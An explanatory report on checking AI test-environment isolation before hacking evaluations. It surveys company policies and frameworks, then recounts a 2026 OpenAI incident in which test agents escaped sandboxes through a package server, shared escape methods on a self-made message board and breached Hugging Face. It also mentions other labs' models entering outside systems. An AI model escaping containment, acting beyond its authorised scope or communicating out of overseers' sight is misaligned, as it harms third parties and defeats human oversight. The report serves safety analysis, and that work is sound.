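# How AI developers check that test environments are isolated before connecting them to outside systems

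## How AI test environments connect to outside systems

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for potentially harmful abilities, such as hacking. The tests run in a test environment, which consists of the machines, network, tools and supporting services the model works with. At its centre is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching anything outside. A sandbox with no connections is awkward to use, because developers have to bring in test software, the model usually runs on other machines, and some tasks need material from the web. Each of these needs creates a connection, and before a test starts someone has to check that the connections lead only where the developer thinks they do.

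### Why developers test models for hacking ability

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how much it would help an attacker, because this determines which safeguards the product needs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began in February 2025 with a set of 40 capture-the-flag tests, in which the model must break into a simulated system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the task does not specify a method. This matters for isolation because a model looking for any way to reach the flag may also examine the surrounding environment.

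Released models come with filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers, which read what goes into and comes out of Claude in real time and block requests for things like malware. If the filters stayed on during a hacking test, testers couldn't tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked the skill or that a filter had intervened. An attacker who got around the filters could use any skill they had hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore switch the filters off for such tests, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several companies. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same reason, which is to measure the most a model can do. The model's own safety training still stays in place unless the developer deliberately tests a version without it.

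A model therefore runs with its weakest safeguards when its developer knows least about it. Anthropic considers this practice "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Repetition makes that condition harder to meet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that hacking tests reward persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%.

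### What a test environment consists of

The sandbox normally contains the computer that the model operates, not the model itself. A control program outside the sandbox sends the task to the model, receives the model's command, runs it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement for Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the same separation on its own platform, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes the control program as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted. The control program makes every call to the model. The sandbox holds no key to the model and by default has no outbound access, meaning that it cannot send traffic beyond its boundary.

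AISI divides isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation controls which tools the model may use and whether it may run code. Host isolation stops the model from taking over the machine the sandbox runs on, and network isolation controls which other systems it can reach. A strong result on one kind is little evidence of how well the sandbox does on the others.

The sandbox is only part of a larger system. AISI divides its evaluation platform into five layers: the test framework, the isolation, the connection to model providers, the machines and data that researchers work with, and the large-scale computing for models the institute hosts itself. Much of this surrounding infrastructure needs ordinary network access. For example, METR's control program is not subject to the sandbox's restrictions and has open outbound access, because it has to reach the model and install packages.

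### The usual connections to the outside

The plainest connection is the one to the model's own interface, the API through which software sends text to the model and gets text back. Anthropic wants this to be the only outside connection in a hacking test by default, with the access keys kept out of the environment. It looks harmless, but some companies offer tools that run on their own servers, web search among them. A search of that kind never crosses the sandbox's network, so the sandbox's network rules cannot block it. METR's *Isolation Levels* tells users to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual for this part of Inspect, has a similar caution: turning off a container's network leaves the web-search tool and the control program's own connections as they were. (A container is a lightweight isolated environment that shares its host machine's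 operating-system core.)

Programs depend on components, called packages, that are published in public registries, and a model solving a realistic task will often need to install some. Instead of letting each sandbox contact the registries, a developer can set up a package server, an internal service that supplies the packages. OpenAI did this to reduce direct external access and make installation more reliable. The sandbox then needs no internet connection, but the package server does if it fetches from public registries. This is the standard example of an indirect path, a route out of a sandbox through a permitted service that can itself reach other systems. OpenAI calls these "transitive paths" and says they also occur in cloud infrastructure and private network links.

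Test environments differ in how much of the web they can reach. OpenAI has a web cache, a service through which some workloads can read internet content under central controls. METR's platform can limit access to a list of named sites. AISI has given models open internet access in hacking tests to make the tests more realistic, though evaluators still disagree about this choice. When METR routes traffic to named sites through its own proxy (an intermediary that inspects each request), it allows little more than read requests by default, but METR notes that even a read request can carry data out.

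Shared credentials are easy to overlook because a password or key is not a network connection, but it determines what a connection can be used for. Until July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads used one common credential for the package server. When runs share a credential, the server cannot readily distinguish between them. If the credential also permits writing, one run can leave files for the next, which links sandboxes that have no direct connection. METR's control program uses short-lived tokens that belong to whoever started the run, which limits how long a leaked token stays useful.

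Finally, the sandbox may belong to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that builds or runs tests of a developer's models. Anthropic uses such evaluators for a wider range of scenarios and for independent judgement. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe a growing reliance on these evaluators, who often get little time and limited information about the models. The developer can also lack information, because its model acts inside a network that the developer did not build, and it may know the settings only from the evaluator's description. Each side can easily assume that the other has checked that the sandbox is isolated.

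### Escape, open path and out-of-scope action

Three things can go wrong with these connections. In an escape, the sandbox is configured as intended, but the model gets out by exploiting a flaw in it. An open path is a connection left available by a configuration mistake, which the model can use without exploiting a flaw. An out-of-scope action is one whose type or target the test did not authorise, and it can happen over a connection that the evaluator granted on purpose. All three occurred in 2026. Models under test at OpenAI escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package server and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models used an open path in a third-party evaluator's environment to enter three organisations' systems. Models at AISI took out-of-scope actions against real people and organisations over internet access they had deliberately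 been given.

Inspect's manual shows how a user can connect a sandbox to the internet by accident. If the user supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one that turns the network off. If the user supplies a custom configuration, perhaps only to give the sandbox more memory, it replaces the generated one, including the line that turned the network off. Docker Compose, the underlying container software, then uses its own default, which includes internet access. An engineer who tried to open a website from inside the sandbox would find the mistake in seconds.

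Trying to load an outside website from inside the sandbox doesn't reveal flaws that a model could use to escape. The website fails to load, as it should, even when such a flaw exists, and developers find the flaw only when someone attacks the sandbox. Neither test catches out-of-scope actions, which a model can take through a connection it is supposed to have while the sandbox holds. As METR writes, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." To guard against these actions, it helps to tell the model clearly what it may touch, use a monitor that can end the run, and decide beforehand whether the task needs the connection at all.

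### Five kinds of check

Reviewers of a test environment can examine its design, verify its configuration, attack the sandbox, test the monitoring and shutdown, and repeat all of this after changes. Developers sometimes describe any one of these steps as checking the sandbox, but each can establish different things.

Reviewers can examine the design before anyone builds the environment. They list everything the sandbox may contact, then everything those services may contact, and ask whether the task needs each connection. This is the natural way to find indirect paths, but it cannot show that the finished environment matches the design.

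Pre-run verification means checking a test environment's configuration before a test begins, and Anthropic wants it done before every evaluation. METR advises users to launch one small run first and read back what the sandbox is allowed to reach. At the stricter isolation level on METR's platform, the software also won't start a run if any of that level's controls is missing, which is better than relying on a person to remember. It is worth testing the connections as well as reading the settings, because a network can behave differently from what a correct-looking configuration file specifies. METR tells users of other companies' sandboxes not to assume that its guarantees apply there.

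Sandbox red-teaming means attacking the sandbox under supervision to check whether a model could escape. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the tested model study the configuration for weaknesses and then try to get out, under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt should take place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a model that breaks out of the first is still inside the second. METR notes that one of its hardened sandboxes appears to expose dangerous controls that are actually imitations, and advises judging an attempt by whether the model reached the host machine. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it shows only that this attacker did not find a way out in the time available.

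A monitor that nobody has tested may not work when the team needs it. To test one, the team can stage a forbidden connection and record how long the alert takes, who receives it, and how long the run continues afterwards. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work as intended, and is developing tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task. METR's platform has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that tears it down immediately. Before the test, a team should know which kind of shutdown it would use and whether that shutdown works with a thousand copies running.

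All of these results go out of date. According to Inspect's manual, the label on a software image can refer to different contents once the publisher updates it, and Inspect's start-up checks do not cover security updates. METR tells the maintainers of its platform to repeat representative runs after an upgrade, and the platform blocks any new sandbox setting that an upgrade introduces until someone has reviewed it. A new model should also count as a change, even if the environment is identical, because a sandbox that contained a weaker model has not been tested against a stronger one.

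### An invented example

Suppose a developer sets up a test machine with a single network rule that lets it contact only the company's package server. An engineer logs in to the machine and tries to open five public websites. Every connection times out, so she records "no internet access: verified" and starts the test.

Her check showed that the test machine had no working direct route to those five sites at that moment, which is decent evidence that the network rule was in force. If a colleague had forgotten the rule, she would have caught the open path.

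But the package server has internet access, because that is how it obtains packages. The link from the test machine to the server and the link from the server to the internet are both intentional. Whether a model could use them to reach the internet depends on how the server handles requests, and her check did not examine the server. She does not know whether it fetches only from the registries on its list or from other addresses too. She also does not know whether the test machine's credential permits changes to the server's settings, or whether the server has a flaw that would let a model take control of it and use its connection. The server may also have access to the company's internal systems, which a test against public websites would not reveal. She had tested only direct links from the test machine, but she wrote down a claim about every chain of links that starts there.

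A design review would find the server's internet connection in a few minutes. The engineer could then repeat her test through the package server by requesting something from it that is not a package. She could also run a supervised attack on the server to look for flaws that don't appear in any settings file. If too much doubt remains, the developer can load the necessary packages in advance and disconnect the server from every outside network, which is called an air gap. Inspect supports a version of this. It can run from software images already on the machine, and it stops with an error before the test if one is missing. But someone then has to know in advance what the task will require, and a model that needs a package not on the list may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

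## What standards, company policies and laws require of test environments

Published guidance on AI testing includes little about checking what a sandbox can reach before a test starts, so a developer can follow much of it and still run a hacking test without that check. The guidance covers who may use a model, how to protect it from theft and which test results call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI introduced the closest thing to a rule in August 2026, after its models had breached Hugging Face. It now requires hacking-related work to meet its strictest security standard before the work can run.

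Some of these texts may leave the test environment unchecked because the people who wrote them were worried about someone stealing the model and gave little thought to what the model might do to others. Other texts deal almost entirely with protecting outsiders, but they also leave the test environment unchecked because their writers were thinking of people who misuse a model.

### Protecting the model and protecting outsiders

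A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Developers therefore restrict who can open the weight files, and they can watch for large transfers out of the machines that hold them.

Those measures do little to protect a company that a model attacks during a test. The weights are not on the machines where the model's commands take effect, so such an attack would not set off any of the alarms around them. Limiting outgoing traffic makes copying a large model slow and conspicuous because it can mean moving hundreds of gigabytes, but a few kilobytes of text may be enough to break into a badly protected server.

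Protections against misuse don't help much either. Developers use filters, account checks and vetting to stop customers from getting a model's help with crimes. In a hacking test, an authorized evaluator asks the model to break into something, and the developer has deliberately switched the filters off. People outside the test then depend on the isolation of the test environment and on whatever restraint the model learned in training.

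A policy written to prevent theft of model weights can also unintentionally protect outsiders from the model, depending on which machines it covers. For example, an air gap meant to stop thieves also contains the model if it surrounds the sandbox as well as the weights.

### RUSI's framework for third-party evaluators

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, held three workshops between October and December 2025 on giving third-party evaluators secure access to AI companies' models. Evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and AI companies took part, and Google supported the project. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert published the resulting framework, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach. They knew of no shared international standard for such access when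 they wrote it.

The paper's main tool is the Access–Risk Matrix, a grid that a developer can consult when an evaluator asks for access. Its rows list eight kinds of access. The first six are querying the model, reading its internal workings, changing them, and seeing its configuration, its training data or the results of earlier tests. The last two are access to the tools and connections around the model and to the computers it runs on. Each row also has an access level, on a scale taken from Charnock and colleagues. At AL1, the evaluator sees little more than the model's answers, and at AL3, the evaluator sees everything.

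The columns list eight risks, including theft. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built a model to build a similar one. Manipulation means altering the model itself, whereas a jailbreak gets past its safety controls without altering it. Weaponisation means using the model to cause real-world harm. The other three risks are accidental exposure of sensitive information, stolen credentials, and access that stays active after the evaluator's permission has ended.

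Having found the row, the developer reads across it. A high rating means that this kind of access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access makes the threat meaningfully worse without being its main mechanism, and a low rating that it contributes indirectly or only a little. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and base them on research, reported incidents and expert consultation. Four of the eight rows look like this:

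| Kind of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | medium | low | n/a | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Changing internals | medium | n/a | high | high | high | medium | medium | high |
| Tools and connections | n/a | n/a | n/a | medium | n/a | n/a | n/a | high |
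| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium | low | medium | medium | high | high |

Finally, the developer looks up the serious risks in a table of technical, procedural and contractual controls. The developer is responsible for the technical controls and shares responsibility for the contractual ones with the evaluator. The table covers seven of the eight risks but omits manipulation, although the authors consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access.

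Hacking tests in a sandbox with some network access fall under the matrix's row for tools and connections, "Environment and Scaffolding", which covers running code, network access and credentials. It is the emptiest row in the matrix. Its medium rating for jailbreaks concerns hidden instructions in outside material that the model reads through its tools. Its high rating for lingering access concerns backdoors in those tools that would let an attacker stay connected. Both ratings cover attackers who use a connection to reach the model, but not a model that uses the connection to reach somebody else.

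The "n/a" under weaponisation is odd because this row includes running code, and the paper's own example of weaponisation is a criminal who used Claude's ability to run code to automate break-ins, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations. The paper also places network configurations at AL3 when it first describes the kinds of access, but the row in the matrix stops at AL2, so an evaluator with control over the sandbox's network settings has no rating to consult.

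Most of this follows from the scope that Hurel and colleagues chose. They distinguish deliberate attacks, accidents and misbehaviour by the model, but concentrate on attacks and accidents, and within those "only on human agency". A badly configured sandbox could count as an accident, and they mention misconfiguration by developers and evaluators as a source of threats. But their measures against accidental exposure are things like secure storage, software that stops data from leaking, and staff training. Their example is Meta's LLaMA model, whose files ended up on a public file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta had given the model to approved researchers.

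The framework's closest equivalent to pre-run verification is a mandatory "security posture" assessment of the evaluator, listed among the controls against stolen credentials. The assessment takes place before the developer grants access, but it covers the organisation rather than the test environment, and the framework does not specify what it should include. An assessor might examine the evaluator's passwords, staff vetting and data storage without checking the network settings for an upcoming test. A developer could close that gap by adding one requirement to the contract, since the framework already includes contractual controls.

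### The Frontier Model Forum's report on cyber risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, based *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) on discussions among experts at its member firms. The report concentrates on preventing people from using AI for cyberattacks and leaves out measures that protect models from compromise. If fear of theft were the only reason other documents fall short on test environments, this one should do better.

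The forum's report also describes the tests in which isolation matters most. According to the forum, developers often run these tests before applying any safety measures, and they also give the model direct access to hacking tools. The forum lists a "strictly controlled testing environment" among the key features of a capture-the-flag test, but the report doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that the environment meets this standard.

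The forum discusses several reasons to doubt scores on these tests. Developers equip their models differently, which makes scores hard to compare, and a model may have seen the solutions during training. Simulated networks usually have no defenders, so a good result there may not carry over to a real company. The forum does not discuss whether a model might leave the simulation and attack a real network, although the report treats fully automated attacks as one of the two main dangers of advanced models.

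The forum defines access controls to include rules about how a model "can interact with external systems", which would cover a sandbox's outbound access. But the table that follows the definition lists only staged deployment, in which a developer releases a model to a small group before offering it more widely.

The forum's advice on checking safeguards applies only to defences against misuse, but it would also suit a sandbox well. The forum advises developers to verify that filters and other protections work under realistic conditions, and to test them together as well as separately, because some weaknesses appear only in combination. An indirect path out of a sandbox is such a weakness, since each of its links can be acceptable on its own.

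### Why company thresholds come too late for the test

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI developers voluntarily committed to identify and manage severe risks and to publish how they would do it. The resulting documents, known as frontier AI frameworks, rely mostly on capability thresholds. The developer tests a model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and adds safeguards if it has.

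As of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed cyber thresholds for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not on the list. A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. A model meets one of Meta's if it can fully automate the compromise of a well-defended, company-sized network. At the lowest of Microsoft's four levels, a model can gather public information about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan an attack.

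These thresholds determine when a developer adds protection, but that can come too late for the test environment. A developer learns that a model can break into a well-defended company network by watching it do so in a test, so the test environment has to contain the model before the developer knows what it can do. Several companies have lower thresholds that trigger precautions earlier, which helps if ability grows in small steps but helps less when a new model is much better than the last one. A company can also have a separate rule that every hacking test needs a verified sandbox whatever the model's rating, but the published thresholds do not include one.

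### Anthropic's policy and roadmap

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July 2026. None of the policy's four main sections requires anyone to verify a test environment. Anthropic has since set out required checks for hacking tests in a separate response to its own incidents.

The policy's central table pairs dangerous abilities with safeguards, and its security measures are mostly meant to prevent theft of model weights. An important exception concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. For these, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage. The argument could rest on dividing up internal systems, restricting what the AI can do and monitoring it. A well-isolated sandbox would fit among those measures.

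However, the recommendation concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during testing, which is serious but far less severe. The recommendation is also meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. It does promise to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months.

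Those reports could still affect test environments. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, the policy commits it to keep following the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. If a future report described how Anthropic checks isolation before each hacking test, dropping the check without reporting it would violate the policy.

Some of Anthropic's older plans resemble pre-run verification more closely. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding description of the security it intended to have for more capable models. It planned to require that new production infrastructure be defined in code, have its security team review infrastructure changes, and regularly audit its cloud settings for mistakes. Having a second person read the settings is a good way to find an unintended connection to outside systems. But a sandbox set up for a week of tests may not count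 as production infrastructure, and an outside evaluator's sandbox is not Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic's current goals are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, after the year's incidents had come to light. The roadmap defines security as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models", which supports the theft explanation. Under alignment, however, it includes making sure that models do not cause harm on their own, so the company also aims to protect outsiders from its models. None of the published goals is about checking test environments before a run, but Anthropic withholds some security details from the public version and may have an internal goal for this.

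The closest published goal is Anthropic's, set for January 2027. The company wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. If the records include hacking tests, this could shorten an incident considerably. But it would not show beforehand that a sandbox is isolated, and a model's activity in someone else's network might leave little trace in Anthropic's records.

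Another project on the roadmap concerns network isolation. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much an air gap would slow its staff down, and it planned to run some of its models on isolated systems soon. The project is part of the company's work on extreme security and covers the systems that run the models. It would also protect outsiders only if the sandboxes were inside the isolated network too.

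The roadmap also set a specific goal with a deadline of January 2027, which Anthropic met early. The goal was to outperform its bug bounties, in which it pays outsiders to find ways past its filters. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the bounties on 8 questions against 3 generations of its biological-weapons filters. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days each time, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. There is no comparable public target for breaking out of a sandbox, which would be a natural next use for the same methods.

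### OpenAI's rule for hacking-related work

OpenAI released the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The framework's highest cyber level, Critical, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

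In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds and that most of the framework dated from 2023. The company also said it would monitor models more closely throughout development and introduce safeguards earlier.

OpenAI's interim rule requires its strictest safeguards for all work with Astra, a model it had not yet released at the time, for models built for hacking, and for every other hacking-related workload. Basing the safeguards on the type of work is a useful difference from the threshold approach because nobody needs to know a model's rating first. Some of Astra's training and tests met the standard, but OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused until staff had moved them to better-protected systems.

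That makes security a condition of running the test, and the other texts set no such condition. How much the rule achieves depends on what the standard includes, how OpenAI establishes that a workload meets it, and whether the rule stays in force. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* called the next framework the bigger test, because it will show whether OpenAI makes its emergency safeguards permanent requirements.

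### Legal duties and outside audits

Company frameworks are voluntary, but lawmakers have borrowed from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. If the frameworks omit test environments, the laws may omit them too, although legislators were free to add other requirements.

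The EU's AI Act, which passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those that pose a systemic risk, to test them for dangerous abilities and have people try to make them misbehave, as Hurel and colleagues explain. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. Developers who sign it promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, versions of the model without its safeguards.

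The promise covers what a developer gives an evaluator, not what the model can reach from the evaluator's machines. As developers honour it more fully, more models will run with reduced safeguards in networks that their developers did not build, which makes checking those networks more important. Hurel and colleagues also point out that the code calls for appropriate access without defining it, so a developer and an evaluator who want to agree on isolation have to work out the terms themselves.

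The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 it has focused on national security, including hidden weaknesses in AI systems from adversary countries.

Companies also keep some of their legal commitments apart from their main safety policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic says in its policy that it deals with legal requirements in separate documents where those requirements go further than the policy. A duty missing from either company's main framework may therefore still apply to that company.

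Whether an outside audit finds a gap like this depends on what the auditor compares the company with. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but not what results they had. Since the main sections have no procedure for checking test environments, Anthropic could pass even if every sandbox were open to the internet. An employee who noticed an unchecked sandbox would also have no clause to cite when reporting it through the company's channel for policy violations.

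Outside reviewers of the Risk Reports have more freedom. They judge whether a report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they can recommend further measures, so a reviewer could well ask how Anthropic knows that its test environments are closed. Anthropic intends to make these reviews regular practice, but its policy currently requires one only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the report on it omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's oversight trust can request a review in other cases.

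Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company and see more than external evaluators usually do. By 15 December 2026 it plans to publish a proposal on how governments could support this, covering who pays the evaluators, what access they need and how they stay independent. To check isolation, the evaluators would need to see a test environment's network settings before a run, even when the environment belongs to one of Anthropic's contractors.

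## OpenAI's test environment before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In late May, more than six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an internal team at OpenAI saw that models had reached the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to prevent it. On-call staff investigated a related alert in late June and let the test continue. In early July, the security team rebuilt the server that the models had taken over. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day a model had reached the internet again. The main source for these events is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026, which describes the decisions but doesn't name the people who made them.

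### How OpenAI built the environment

OpenAI trained and tested models in the same research environment, which gave every run its own container. Inside the container, the model had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI set the network boundary separately from the container, so outbound access could differ from task to task. It intended some workloads to run without internet access or tools, and gave others limited browsing or package installation.

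The packages came from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory software. Tasks that needed the web could use the web cache. OpenAI wanted these controls to stop unauthorised outgoing traffic, keep models away from prohibited destinations and show staff what each model was doing on the network. It says it weighed security against usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

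ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the breach, ran in an environment whose only intended connection was to a package server. OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated" in its first public statement, on 21 July. It later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI has not described those checks, so outsiders can't tell whether they included attacks on the package server or only on the container. The company also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not use it during the ExploitGym tests.

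OpenAI had considered how to contain a model inside its sandbox. On 1 July one of its engineers, Abhishek Bhardwaj, gave a public talk on sandbox design, which the technology news site The Stack later summarised. He argued for small virtual machines instead of ordinary containers. Each virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, so a model that takes control of everything inside it still doesn't control the physical machine. This protects the host well, but it doesn't limit what a model can do through a network service it is allowed to use. By the time of the talk, models under test had controlled the package server for several days.

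### The assumption that failed

The sandbox had no direct internet access, and its design relied on this to keep models off the internet. But the package server provided an indirect path, because models found flaws that let them use it to contact other addresses. OpenAI later concluded that blocking direct access was not enough when workloads could reach and exploit shared services.

The server also connected the sandboxes to one another. Running copies of the models, which OpenAI calls agents, used their shared credential to leave notes for each other on the server, and the notes grew into what the company calls a message board. No agent had to exploit a flaw to use the board. An agent that had worked out how to reach the internet could then share the method there with agents in other sandboxes.

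A package server is a large piece of software, so the models had a lot to attack. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that JFrog credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws in its release notes for a repaired version. OpenAI's models found some of these during the review after the breach, so the agents may not have used all eight. JFrog confirmed that it had fixed the flaw that allowed the escape, according to Fortune (2026).

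The web cache was a second indirect path. On 26 May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face with credentials that other people had accidentally made public, and set up a relay there for further requests. OpenAI mentions no flaw in the cache, so the cache's rules apparently allowed more than reading web pages. The company has found no evidence that this activity contributed to the July breach. Fixing only the package server that day would still have left the cache route open.

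### Late May: a team sees models on the internet

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop what was happening. The table shows the main dates and the number of days between them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | – |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and let the run continue | 32 |
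| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package server offline | 8 |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 2 |
| 8 July | Agents find a new route to the internet | 1 |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises the link | 9 |

The problems began during ordinary training exercises. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the web, but it had no internet access. It tried to get online through the package server and failed. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a data file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Agents found more such notes the next day and added their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes.

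At about the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board, which showed that sandboxes could communicate, and cases of forbidden internet access, which showed that models could get out of them. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone decided to carry on. The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board.

A fuller review would have checked which other workloads depended on the same server. These included the hacking tests, in which models run with their filters off, so a problem that came up in a spreadsheet exercise also affected OpenAI's most dangerous tests. A reviewer should also have asked whether training could safely continue while the route was open. The model that later led the breach trained during this period. OpenAI found in its investigation that models sometimes earned rewards in training for probing the systems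 around them, and that this probing increased during one of the training runs behind this model. The open route may therefore have taught the model to look for such routes, in addition to letting it out.

Willison (2026) suggested that a company running thousands of training tasks in parallel could easily miss a few agents leaving messages on a package server. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* summarises similar accounts from Reuters, whose sources said that tests sometimes produced data faster than staff could follow and ran on a system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI told Reuters that the reports contained "several inaccuracies" but gave no examples. The amount of data could explain why the team didn't discover the notes until two weeks after the first one, but it doesn't explain the following month, when the team already knew about them.

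### 27 June: staff let the run continue

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of the package server. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network for services it could connect to. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

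OpenAI has not explained this advice or said whether anyone more senior reviewed it. One possible reason for the advice is that hacking tests are supposed to produce scanning and break-ins, so a responder who traces an alarming signal to such a test may think the test explains it.

At that point, a reviewer would have learned the most by checking whether the package server was one of the test's targets. It wasn't, so the agents' actions were out of scope, even if they would have been normal against a simulated system. The reviewer could then have checked what access the agents had by then. A list of the server's administrators would have shown two accounts that no employee had created. The reviewer could also have asked whether anyone at OpenAI had seen agents use the server this way before, as the team from late May had.

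The agents kept control of the server for another eight days, and by 29 June they were running their own commands on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the alert and the late-May sighting among the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The 27 June alert was one that OpenAI did not act on. The monitoring tool raised it within about a day of the takeover, and responders correctly identified the source but made the wrong decision about how to respond.

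### 5 to 7 July: OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing

The agents eventually exposed their activity by overloading the server, which stopped working late on 4 July. Responders opened a security incident the next day at 19:50 UTC. They found an unauthorised administrator account, unauthorised storage areas and changed settings. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July.

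OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

By then the responders knew that models under test had taken over a server outside their sandboxes. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand how important the communication between agents was. OpenAI's on-call responders had identified a message board on 27 June, so this was the second time that the information had not reached the people making the decision. It may have been available to them, because agents had posted instructions on the board for getting out of their sandboxes, and OpenAI had kept the old server's storage. Someone who read the preserved files would probably have found the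 instructions.

The repairs dealt with the attack that responders had found, but sandboxes could still reach the server, which could still reach the internet. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to contact outside addresses through the rebuilt server, but three failures are weak evidence that the server was safe. OpenAI doesn't say who or what made the attempts.

A model reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July, at most about 24 hours after tests resumed. OpenAI gives the date they resumed but not the hour. By that afternoon, agents also had a new message board. OpenAI had removed the shared credential, but the rebuilt server accepted some write requests from users who hadn't logged in.

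An engineer could have found that second problem before the restart with a simple pre-run check, by trying to write to the server without a credential. Finding the new route to the internet would have been harder. Someone would have had to attack the rebuilt server under supervision, preferably with the model that was about to use it, and even that might have missed the flaw. OpenAI does not report running either test before 7 July.

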